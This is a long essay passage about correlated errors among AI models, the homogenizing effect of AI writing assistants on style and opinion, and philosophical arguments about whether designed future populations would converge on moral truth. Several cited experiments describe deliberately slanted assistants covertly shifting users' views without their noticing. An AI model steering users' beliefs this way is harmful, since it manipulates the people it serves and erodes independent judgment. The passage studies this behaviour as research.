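Forecasting is a good way to measure how independent advisers are, because their errors can eventually be checked against what happened. For *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, published in May 2026, Theodor Spiro collected 568 yes-or-no questions settled between 2019 and 2025 on Metaculus, a website where people forecast events. He asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of a yes on each question, then subtracted the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no) to get each model's error.

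The errors of GPT-4o and Claude had a correlation of 0.82, and those of the other two pairs 0.75 and 0.74, for an average of 0.77. Earlier research typically found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. The models may have seen some of the outcomes in training, but when Spiro removed 154 questions that all three had answered correctly with extreme confidence, the average was still 0.78.

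The formula for the effective number of independent sources gives 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77), or about 1.2, for the three models.

| Sources | Error correlation | Three count as | Any number count as at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human forecasters, low estimate | 0.1 | 2.5 | 10 |
| Human forecasters, high estimate | 0.3 | 1.9 | 3.3 |
| The three companies' models | 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

Spiro gives the figure for three models as about 1.3, which is the upper limit this formula allows for any number of such models. Either way, someone who distrusts one company's model and checks its answer against two others learns little more than she did from the first.

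A high correlation doesn't prove that the models share a fault. If two people each give a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads, their errors will be identical whichever side comes up, even though neither has made a mistake. Some of the 0.77 correlation must come from events nobody could have foreseen. The human figures come from separate research, so the difference may also be smaller than it looks.

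### Did the forecasters copy the models?

Spiro also looked for signs that people had taken on the models' errors. For 179 questions that were open before and after ChatGPT's release, he compared the Metaculus crowd's last forecast before November 2022 with its first after the start of February 2023. The crowd had moved towards the models' answers, with a correlation of 0.20. But the crowd was also moving towards the truth as news came in, and so were the models' answers, which Spiro collected in 2025. Once he allowed for this, the crowd had closed only about 2% of the gap between its old forecast and the models', and the true figure could easily have been zero.

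This is weak evidence that people resist AI advice. If the real effect was 2%, the study had only a 23% chance of detecting it, and the data are consistent with an effect of up to about 7%. None of the three models existed in February 2023, so forecasters who consulted an AI system must have used an earlier one, whose errors may have been different. Metaculus users were also much more accurate than these three models, so they had little reason to copy them.

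The study's last result suggests that the influence went from people to the models. On questions settled before ChatGPT, the crowd and the models tended to overestimate the same kinds of event. Both, for example, put the chance of a yes on technology questions about 25 percentage points too high on average. Across five topics, the correlation between their biases was 0.87. For questions settled later it was −0.28, but with only five topics and 60 later questions, that change could be luck. Spiro infers that the models had learned people's existing biases from their training text. If so, even the first person to consult a model wasn't getting a fully independent opinion. The model may have confirmed her hunch because both had picked it up from the same culture.

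### What AI does to writing

Homogenization is the loss of differences between people or groups because they use the same system or source. Each of them may notice only the benefits. In 2024 Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser found that writers who used AI produced more creative stories, but the stories as a set were less varied. *The convergence paradox* points out that this loss of variety belongs to the whole set and need not be visible in any one story.

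*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) tested whether AI can have this effect across two cultures. Sixty Indians and 58 Americans wrote in English about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival, and wrote an email asking the boss for two weeks' leave. For 65 of them, GPT-4o suggested how to finish each sentence as they typed.

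The researchers used software to score how similar the essays were in meaning. Indian and American essays on the same topic scored 0.48 on average without suggestions and 0.54 with them, where 1 would mean identical. A program trained to guess the writer's country was right 90.6% of the time without suggestions and 83.5% with them. On the emails alone, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%, and always guessing India would have been right 55% of the time. The Indian writers moved further towards American style than the Americans moved towards Indian style. Those who described the festival of Diwali without AI wrote about worshipping the goddess Laxmi, while those with AI wrote more about gifts and family gatherings.

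The increase in similarity is modest, and the evidence for it is weaker than the significance test suggests. The test treated 4,176 pairs of AI-assisted essays as independent observations, but the essays came from only 65 people, and each essay belonged to about thirty pairs.

Switching to another company's system may not help much, because different models often give similar answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models, 50 times each. For the 25 models they report in detail, answers from different models had an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82. Asked to advertise a range of iPhone cases, GPT-4o and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". But the lower end of that range is unremarkable, since Schaeffer and colleagues found that even answers with different ideas typically score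 about 0.7. They also got more varied answers just by changing the request, for instance by telling the model to write as a poet known for startling images.

### What AI does to opinions

A change in style needn't change what anyone believes. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) tested beliefs in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They had 1,506 people write a post about whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them an assistant set up to favour one answer. The assistant shifted both what people wrote and the opinions they reported in a survey afterwards.

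In 2026 Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues reported a larger test of over 2,500 people, on topics such as the death penalty and whether felons should vote. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, people who saw slanted suggestions moved almost half a point towards the AI's position on a five-point scale. Even those who accepted none of the suggestions moved. About three quarters of the people who had AI help thought the suggestions were reasonable and balanced. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write* reports that warning people about the slant made no difference. Asking people whether a system has influenced them is therefore a poor way to find out.

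Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, changed people's moral outlook rather than their view of one issue. They had 124 people judge 20 moral dilemmas alone, discuss the same dilemmas with a chatbot a week later, and judge them alone again two weeks after that. One chatbot argued from moral rules and the other from consequences. People who talked to the rule-based chatbot gave more weight to rules, and the others gave more weight to consequences. Both effects remained two weeks later, although the effect on rules had partly faded.

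All these researchers slanted their assistants on purpose. Their experiments show that slanted assistants can shift people's views, but if two companies slanted their systems in opposite ways, their users' views would move apart. AI systems would make their users more alike only if the systems leaned the same way, and there is some evidence that they do. In *Growth First, Care Second?*, Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026) gave 5,728 dilemmas from Reddit to models from three companies. All three models tended to favour exploration and growth over kindness and close relationships. The study didn't test whether people follow such advice.

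An adviser can also make people more alike without having any view of its own. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), a chatbot urged people who had judged an act harshly to be more lenient, and people who had judged it mildly to be stricter. The study had only 53 participants, but a system that always argued against each user's view could move a whole population towards the middle.

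Ordinary writing assistance has a more mixed effect. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 1,501 British adults write paragraphs about political proposals. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another version from each person's rating, notes or paragraph. Writers edited the AI version only 23% of the time and preferred it to their own 63% of the time. Over 10,000 readers then rated all the paragraphs without knowing which ones AI had written.

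The AI paragraphs seemed more alike on 22 of the 29 qualities that readers rated. For example, writers who had sounded unsure gained about 18 points for confidence on a 100-point scale, while those who had already sounded confident gained only about 3. But the AI versions made the writers' political opinions seem more extreme, by about 4.5 points, so two opponents could sound more alike while seeming to disagree more. The three companies' models distorted the paragraphs in the same directions, so someone who had only the AI versions would judge the writers' views less accurately, whichever model the writers had used.

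### How much resistance protects

People often ignore AI advice. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of faces looked more happy or more sad and then saw an AI system's answer. When the AI's answer differed from theirs, they changed their minds only about a third of the time.

Even so, that much deference greatly reduces how much evidence a large crowd provides. Suppose otherwise independent people defer to a shared adviser in a third of their disagreements with it, and the adviser is right as often as they are. Their accuracy stays the same, but the correlation between any two people's errors rises from zero to one ninth, the square of a third. Three such people still count as about 2.5 independent ones, but a million count as only nine. If they deferred in one disagreement in ten, a million would count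 as about a hundred. The reduction is smaller for real crowds, because people share errors even without an adviser. At a correlation of 0.2, the middle of the range for human forecasters, a million people already count as only five.

Rejection rates can also be misleading. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, writers accepted only 12% of the suggestions they saw, but AI-generated text made up about half of the average Indian essay.

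A system that adapts to each user may do less harm. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) uses a mathematical model to work out when personalised assistants can preserve differences between writers. If a system's answers only confirmed what each valley already believed, they would be bad advice, but they would leave the valleys independent. The valleys would still agree about whatever they had agreed about before, and this would be nearly as good evidence as the earlier agreement.

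The founders of each valley sent the dissenters away, so the people there might be unusually vulnerable to an AI adviser that favors particular opinions. In the simulations of *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026), even a neutral model had more influence on groups of like-minded people than on mixed groups. The paper suggests this is because like-minded people keep reinforcing one another's opinions, so only the model offers a different view.

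Nobody has followed separate populations for years to see whether small effects like these build up, level off or fade.

### Better arguments or default wording

People who consult the same AI system may come to agree because it gave them a good argument, or because they accepted the first idea or phrase it offered. As with moral ideas that spread between societies, their being persuaded is still some evidence for a view if they accept good arguments more often than bad ones. But if they only accept whatever the system offers first, their agreement is evidence only of what it offered.

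The default is clearly responsible in some cases. When the Indian writers began to describe their favourite food, GPT-4o always suggested pizza or sushi first, without arguing for either. *Reactive Writers* (2026) describes how this can extend to opinions. People who write with AI spend less effort recalling their own ideas and more on judging its suggestions, so they may never think of an idea it doesn't suggest. Mor Naaman, who worked on several of these experiments, writes down his own thoughts before he asks AI for help.

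Williams-Ceci and colleagues compared the two explanations more directly by showing some people the AI's arguments as a fixed list. PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* reports that the list changed people's views less than the interactive suggestions did. If the arguments alone had caused the shift, the way people received them should have made little difference. But the people who rejected every suggestion had still read them, so argument may explain part of the shift.

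Another test is to have the same system argue for opposite conclusions to different people. If users respond to the quality of arguments, the better-supported side should persuade more of them. In the experiment by Lyu and colleagues, the two chatbots were about equally persuasive, which suggests that the system's slant determined what people came to believe. However, rules and consequences may both matter morally, so both groups could have learned something. Researchers could get a clearer answer by using obscure factual questions, because they can check which side is right. The effects lasted two weeks, but that doesn't show that users responded to the quality of the arguments, since people also remember advertising slogans.

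Researchers could also give every user the same argument but vary its wording and the order of the options. Agreement should then largely disappear if it came from the default wording, but remain if it came from the argument.

The most useful experiment might be to have the system give half its users a sound argument for some conclusion and the other half an equally fluent version with one faulty step. If both versions persuaded equally many people, the users' agreement would show only that the system is persuasive. If the sound version persuaded 60% and the faulty one 40%, each person's acceptance would have a likelihood ratio of 1.5, and acceptance by a large majority of people who had judged the argument separately would be good evidence that it was sound.

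## Designed populations of the far future

The founders of the three valleys started with ordinary children, whom they could teach, reward and punish. They couldn't choose what a baby would be capable of loving. Founders in the far future may be able to, by editing genes or building minds as software. If they chose a population's every conviction in advance, those convictions would be about as open to debunking as any could be.

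In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse ask whether the people who shape such a future would come to agree on the right view of what is good, if there is one. The woman in the valley already knows that people agree and wants to know whether they are right. The two questions are connected, because if people would seldom converge on the truth even in good conditions, any agreement they do reach may well have another cause.

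### Would people converge on the good?

MacAskill and Moorhouse consider "WAM-convergence", short for widespread, accurate and motivational convergence. It requires most people with power to understand correctly what makes the future good and to want to bring that about, whatever it turns out to be. A woman who helps the poor, and would do so in the same way whatever she learned about ethics, doesn't have this motive. Many readers of early drafts expected this kind of convergence. They thought that even a world dictator would have a good chance of working out what is best and doing it.

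MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that far-future populations will agree on values, and think present agreement is weak evidence that they will. People agree on the value of health, wealth and autonomy partly because these are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who values only pleasure and someone who values only getting what one wants will both build hospitals. But with enough technology, the first might aim for uniform bliss in which people hardly want anything, and the second might think that a poor life.

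People also conform. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until 1890, when its president, under heavy pressure from the American government, announced a revelation against the practice. Most Mormons now disapprove of it.

*Convergence and Compromise* suggests that the past shift to liberal values may owe more to historical accident, economic conditions or pressure to conform than to insight. A footnote borrows an image from the writer Douglas Hofstadter, in which friends stand along a beach at sunset and each sees the line of light on the water pointing straight at her. People who got their values from modern culture will likewise see history as heading towards them.

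### A walk from one starting point

MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue that people agree because they have barely begun to reflect. Two people who start at the same spot and walk ten metres in any direction will still be close together, but if they walk a hundred miles, even a small difference in direction will leave them far apart.

The essay also has a version in which the walkers wander at random, and the expected distance between them grows with the square root of time. A hundred miles is about 16,000 times as far as ten metres, so two people walking in straight lines would be about 16,000 times further apart after a hundred miles than after ten metres. Two who wandered at random for 16,000 times as long would be only about 127 times further apart. The model therefore supports the direction of the argument better than any particular amount of divergence.

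Neither version includes anything that might draw the walkers together. If something pulled them back more strongly the further they strayed, they would separate at first and then stop. Early agreement therefore mostly reflects where the walkers started, but agreement late in the walk is evidence of a pull. That pull could be moral truth or a guide whom all the walkers hired.

### Free parameters

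The main argument against convergence is that moral theories leave many choices open, which MacAskill and Moorhouse call free parameters. Suppose two people come to accept classical utilitarianism, the view that we should produce as much happiness as possible. They still have to agree on what happiness is, which kinds of brain or machine produce it most efficiently, and which experiences are best, including many that nobody has ever had. If moral realism is false, it is hard to see why separate people would settle all these questions the same way. Methods of reflection have free parameters too, such as how far a person is willing to move from her present values.

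Small chances of disagreement add up quickly. If two people had a 90% chance of agreeing on each of ten such choices, and the choices were independent, they would agree on all ten only 35% of the time. With thirty choices, the figure would be 4%.

Some readers objected that, after reflection, they would also want other people's desires to be satisfied. The paper compares them to a six-year-old who is sure that she and a classmate will be best friends forever, when both may change beyond recognition. One could also reply that everyone can at least agree on the value of experiences that creatures are naturally drawn to. But people already value feelings during hard exercise and sad films that they would find unpleasant in other settings.

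In their view, realism makes shared beliefs more likely, but not necessarily shared action. The correct morality might seem alien to most people. Some would avoid learning about it, and others would learn it but not change how they act.

If this argument is sound, agreement between separate populations on many free parameters would be remarkable, as it is when two bystanders both mention the same green scarf. But the agreement could not be a shared discovery if there were no moral facts to discover. It would make both moral realism and an unknown connection between the populations more probable.

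### Humans, aliens and machines

For readers who find the idea of moral realism confused, MacAskill and Moorhouse restate the question as a prediction about who would converge. Perhaps almost no beings with different preferences would, or humans would converge with one another but not with aliens or AI systems, or a fair share of all three would reach the same views from very different starting points. They think the second possibility is less plausible than people assume, because shared human preferences are too vague to settle so many free parameters. They argue that if humans converged that precisely, something about the world itself would probably be the cause, and it should lead other beings to the same views.

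Convergence from distant starting points would be good evidence of a common influence, but that influence need not be moral. In a December 2025 talk, published as *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that competition itself produces cooperative values. Groups that cooperate beat individuals who don't, so their members develop affection, anger at cheats and rules such as "thou shalt not steal". He expects societies of AI systems to develop something similar if no system is much stronger than the rest, they can gain from trade, they remember who cheated them, and they can't calculate exactly when cheating would benefit them. If they could calculate that, they would have no use for simple rules. If he is right, aliens and machines could agree with us about theft because they had faced the same problem. Competition is a much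 weaker explanation for agreement on free parameters, since it is hard to see how it would favour one exact theory of happiness.

In *Dialogue*, the AI safety researcher Davidad claims that one convergence has already happened. He thinks leading language models have grasped a natural concept of goodness instead of merely copying human values, because the most efficient way to become capable is to learn nearly all human concepts and correct them. His discussion partner replied that models give contradictory moral answers depending on how people ask. *What can we say about the cosmic host* reports early tests in which different families of models tended towards different positions. Even if Davidad is right, these models started from human writing, so they didn't reach agreement with humans from a distant starting point.

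### Replies from readers

*Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) summarised the essay on an online forum. A reader called OscarD was more hopeful, writing that most people don't look for moral truth, but a few do, and over many generations they could gradually influence the rest. Moorhouse answered that this works only if the better views are also more persuasive, and that bad ideas may spread more easily even among people who reason very well. OscarD thought this influence would still help if truth and popularity were unrelated. That may be so, but an idea's popularity would then not be evidence that it is true.

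OscarD also objected that nothing justified drawing the walk in two dimensions. Moorhouse agreed that the choice was arbitrary and said people would diverge faster in more dimensions.

In a *Better Futures Discussion Thread* in 2026, Moorhouse contrasted people who want the future to remain recognisably human with people who would welcome successors with very different values. He thought it coherent to want whatever is ultimately valuable, without knowing what that is, and to trust the processes that guide the future to find it, but he said the Better Futures essays make this view look less tenable than it first appears. Another reader questioned the essays' comparison of reaching the best futures to an expedition to a small island, and preferred to imagine society as a ship drifting through better and worse waters. The reader asked why we shouldn't improve the ship, since the authors themselves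 doubt that anyone will reach the island.

The people steering a far-future society would have to tell better outcomes from worse. They might judge by how satisfied everyone is, but someone who designs a population can also design its satisfaction.

### Five settlements

In an imagined case that combines these worries, five founders each start a settlement around a different star. One designs people who love contemplation, another designs people who love contests, and the other three design people who love large families, craftsmanship and worship respectively. The settlements never exchange messages. Several centuries later a traveller visits all five, and nearly everybody in each one says that their own way of life is good.

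Everyone in a settlement has the same design, so their opinions add little to what one of them would have said. Even if each settlement has a billion people and the traveller has heard five billion favourable opinions, those opinions come from at most five sources, one for each founder.

The founders weren't independent either. All five studied on Earth, where they read the same philosophers and learned the same idea of a successful life. They also asked AI advisers for help with their designs. The advisers came from different companies but had learned from much of the same text and made many of the same mistakes. The companies may also have relied on very few people. MacAskill said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that a few people in a handful of companies currently decide the character of AI systems.

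If the founders' errors about what makes a good life had a correlation of 0.5, five settlements would count as about 1.7 independent ones. Adding a hundred more settlements, with founders from the same schools and advisers from the same companies, would not raise that number above two.

| Explanation | What the traveller finds | Effect on the count |
|---|---|---|
| Contact | No messages after the founders left Earth | None |
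| Common source | The same education and similar advisers | Reduces five sources to fewer than two |
| Common pressure | Every settlement needs people willing to stay and work | Could produce approval in all five, whether or not life there is good |
| Recognition | Possibly, if the inhabitants can judge their lives for themselves | Up to five sources |

The last row matters most because, if the inhabitants can only repeat what their designers gave them, the traveller is in effect asking five founders with similar educations to judge their own work.

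### Why the traveller hears no complaints

Founders can choose to create only people who will approve. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that people may one day design digital minds "never to complain" while willingly doing work that might be bad for them. Much past moral progress came from people protesting their own treatment, and nobody could expect such protest from these minds.

A mild version of this practice already exists. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* describes how the company's AI model, Claude, uses a document about its intended character to write training material. The company can then use this material to make later models fit that description. If a later model endorses the document, that is some evidence that the training worked, but not much evidence that the document is right.

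No designer is perfect, though, so the traveller should listen carefully for complaints. Suppose 99% of designed populations approve of their lives if those lives are good, and 95% approve even if they are bad. Approval then raises the probability that a life is good from 50% to only 51%. Disapproval is five times as likely if the life is bad, so it lowers the probability from 50% to 17%.

The traveller may also have missed the complaints because the people who made them are gone. Cicero tells of Diagoras, an atheist whose friend showed him the many pictures hung in a temple by sailors who had prayed in a storm and survived. Diagoras asked where the pictures were of those who had drowned. Settlements that reject their own way of life may break up, and then no traveller will visit them.

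The damage depends on what the traveller wants to know. Suppose she wants to find out whether the founders' shared method of design gives people good lives. If it does, 80% of settlements come to approve of their way of life, and if it doesn't, 40% do. The settlements decide separately, and any that disapproves breaks up. Five approvals out of five would normally raise the probability that the method works from 50% to 97%. But if the traveller can only meet settlements that approve, finding five of them leaves the probability at 50%. If she then learns that there were originally twelve settlements and that the other seven broke up because their people disapproved, the probability falls to about 1%.

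The people of a settlement may also keep it going by changing their customs until they like them, or by changing their tastes until the customs seem good. Whenever the traveller arrives, she will find them content with where they have ended up, like the friends on the beach who each saw the light pointing at them.

People who consult language models may be selected in a similar way. Davidad said that talking to the models had restored his confidence in a natural concept of goodness. His partner pointed out that people stop using such systems when the answers don't make sense to them, so those who continue are the ones who find the models convincing.

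### Agreement that no founder intended

Some agreements would be harder to explain by design. Suppose that none of the founders thought about promises made to the dead, but all five settlements come to believe that such promises are binding, even when breaking them would harm no living person. The traveller can't explain this belief by saying that the founders wanted it.

The traveller should still look for a shared cause. Every founder may have wanted loyal people, and loyalty to the living may have extended to the dead without anyone planning it. Different language models have also developed similar preferences that no company seems to have intended. She could check whether the belief is stronger in settlements whose founders worked harder to design loyalty. She could also look for a settlement whose founder used no AI adviser. If its people hold the same belief, the advisers can't be the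 whole explanation.

Agreement among the settlements would be stronger evidence if it extended to details that loyalty doesn't determine, such as whether a promise to a dead person lapses after a century. Even then, they might all have found the rule in the same old law book.

### Agreement against the founders' interests

Courts sometimes give extra weight to a statement that harms the person who makes it, since people seldom invent such things. Similarly, founders have no obvious reason to design people who will condemn them. Suppose each population was designed to accept that its founder's descendants have the right to choose the next generation's values. Suppose also that 5% of populations will reject this arrangement if it is just, and 20% will if it is unjust. One rejection then raises the probability that it is unjust from 50% to 80%, and five independent rejections make it almost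 certain.

A modified version of the example adds a 5% chance that something unrelated to justice would make all five reject the privilege, such as a stirring Earth novel about rebellion that every founder left in the library.

| Verdict on the founders' privilege | Probability it is unjust, with no shared cause | With a 5% chance of a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| One settlement rejects it, others unknown | 80% | 71% |
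| Three reject it and two accept it | 98% | 98% |
| All five reject it | over 99% | 50% |

Unanimous agreement among the populations is almost no evidence if the same novel might have persuaded them all. The same is true of ten sources that give the same answer but may share a cause. A split verdict is much stronger evidence, because it rules out a novel that would have persuaded everyone. In reality, a novel might persuade only some populations, which would weaken the evidence from a split verdict too.

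The traveller also has to consider the inhabitants' own interests. They would gain by taking power from the founders' descendants, so they might condemn the privilege whether or not it was unjust. Cofnas similarly thinks ordinary people came to demand equality because it suited them. A belief that went against the interests of both founders and inhabitants would be better evidence. Suppose each settlement depends on digital servants who never complain. The founders profit from them, and the inhabitants live comfortably because of them. If the inhabitants of all five settlements still came to believe that creating such servants was wrong, neither group's interests would explain the belief, and neither would demands from the servants.

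Even this belief could have a common source. The AI advisers might all have picked up the concern from the same twenty-first-century essays about digital minds and passed it on. The traveller could look for the arguments that first persuaded people in each settlement. If the arguments were different, and based on what people had noticed about their own servants, a shared set of essays would be a less likely explanation.

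### Agreement that survives revision

Suppose next that the inhabitants learn to revise their own values, so that anyone tired of loving contests can stop. If they all keep their values, the traveller may think that those values have passed a hard test.

The test would be easy to pass if the populations used their present values to decide which changes to make. A man who loves contests will probably see losing that love as a loss, so he will turn the offer down. His founder could also have made him reluctant to change. The traveller would learn more from people who had changed a great deal in other ways. If the five populations revised their religion, family life and sense of humour until they had little else in common, but all still believed that cruelty is wrong, there would have to be some reason that belief had survived.

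Hassan describes a moral disagreement as fundamental if it would persist among people who are rational, know all the relevant non-moral facts and are willing to change their minds. An agreement that persisted in the same conditions would deserve more attention than an unexamined one. But people in all five settlements might revise their values with help from similar AI advisers. Moorhouse said in the 2026 thread that moral reasoning is hard to train, because people disagree about what good moral reasoning looks like and so can't supply uncontroversial right answers. Advisers trained on the same disputed examples could lead everyone to the same mistake.

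The best sign would be people acquiring a belief they had not started with. If one founder had designed people to enjoy cruelty, and they gave it up while the other four populations kept disapproving of it, their design could not explain the change. This is close to the test with humans, aliens and machines. The traveller would then need to rule out a pressure common to all five populations, perhaps by checking whether cruelty had been causing feuds.

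### Judging one another's lives

Herodotus says that after the Greeks defeated the Persian fleet at Salamis, their commanders voted on who deserved the first and second prizes for valour. Each commander put himself first, but most put Themistocles second. The second-place votes were strong evidence for Themistocles, even though the first-place votes didn't help to choose a winner.

Like the commanders voting for first place, the five settlements all say "our way of life is good", but each is talking about a different way of life. When the people who love contests approve of their own life, they aren't giving a second opinion about contemplation. If the traveller asked each population about the others, she could get four outside opinions on each way of life.

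Suppose that half of all designed ways of life are good, each independently of the others. Suppose also that either all five populations can judge whether a way of life is good or none can, and that the two cases are equally likely. If they can, they approve of a way of life only if it is good. If they can't, they approve of their own because they were made to, and have an even chance of approving of any other.

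| What the traveller knows | Probability that the contemplatives' life is good |
|---|---|
| The contemplatives approve of their own life | 67% |
| All five populations approve of their own lives | 52% |
| The other four approve of the contemplatives' life | 94% |

The contemplatives' satisfaction is weaker evidence once we learn that everyone else is satisfied too. If the five populations could judge whether a life is good, they would probably have found at least one bad life among the five, so universal satisfaction suggests that none of them can. If the founders' shared education led them to design lives that were either all good or all bad, the figure in the second row would rise to 67%, which is still no higher than the figure when we hear from the contemplatives alone.

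Opinions about other settlements can also share a cause. If the founders all learned on Earth never to criticise a foreign culture, and designed their people to follow that rule, four favourable opinions would raise the probability only to 67%. The traveller could test for such a rule by describing an obviously miserable settlement and asking whether life there is good. Designs can also bias people against strangers, so the lovers of contests may despise a quiet life however good it is. If they visit the contemplatives and come home saying that life there is better than their own, neither their design nor their pride would explain that opinion.
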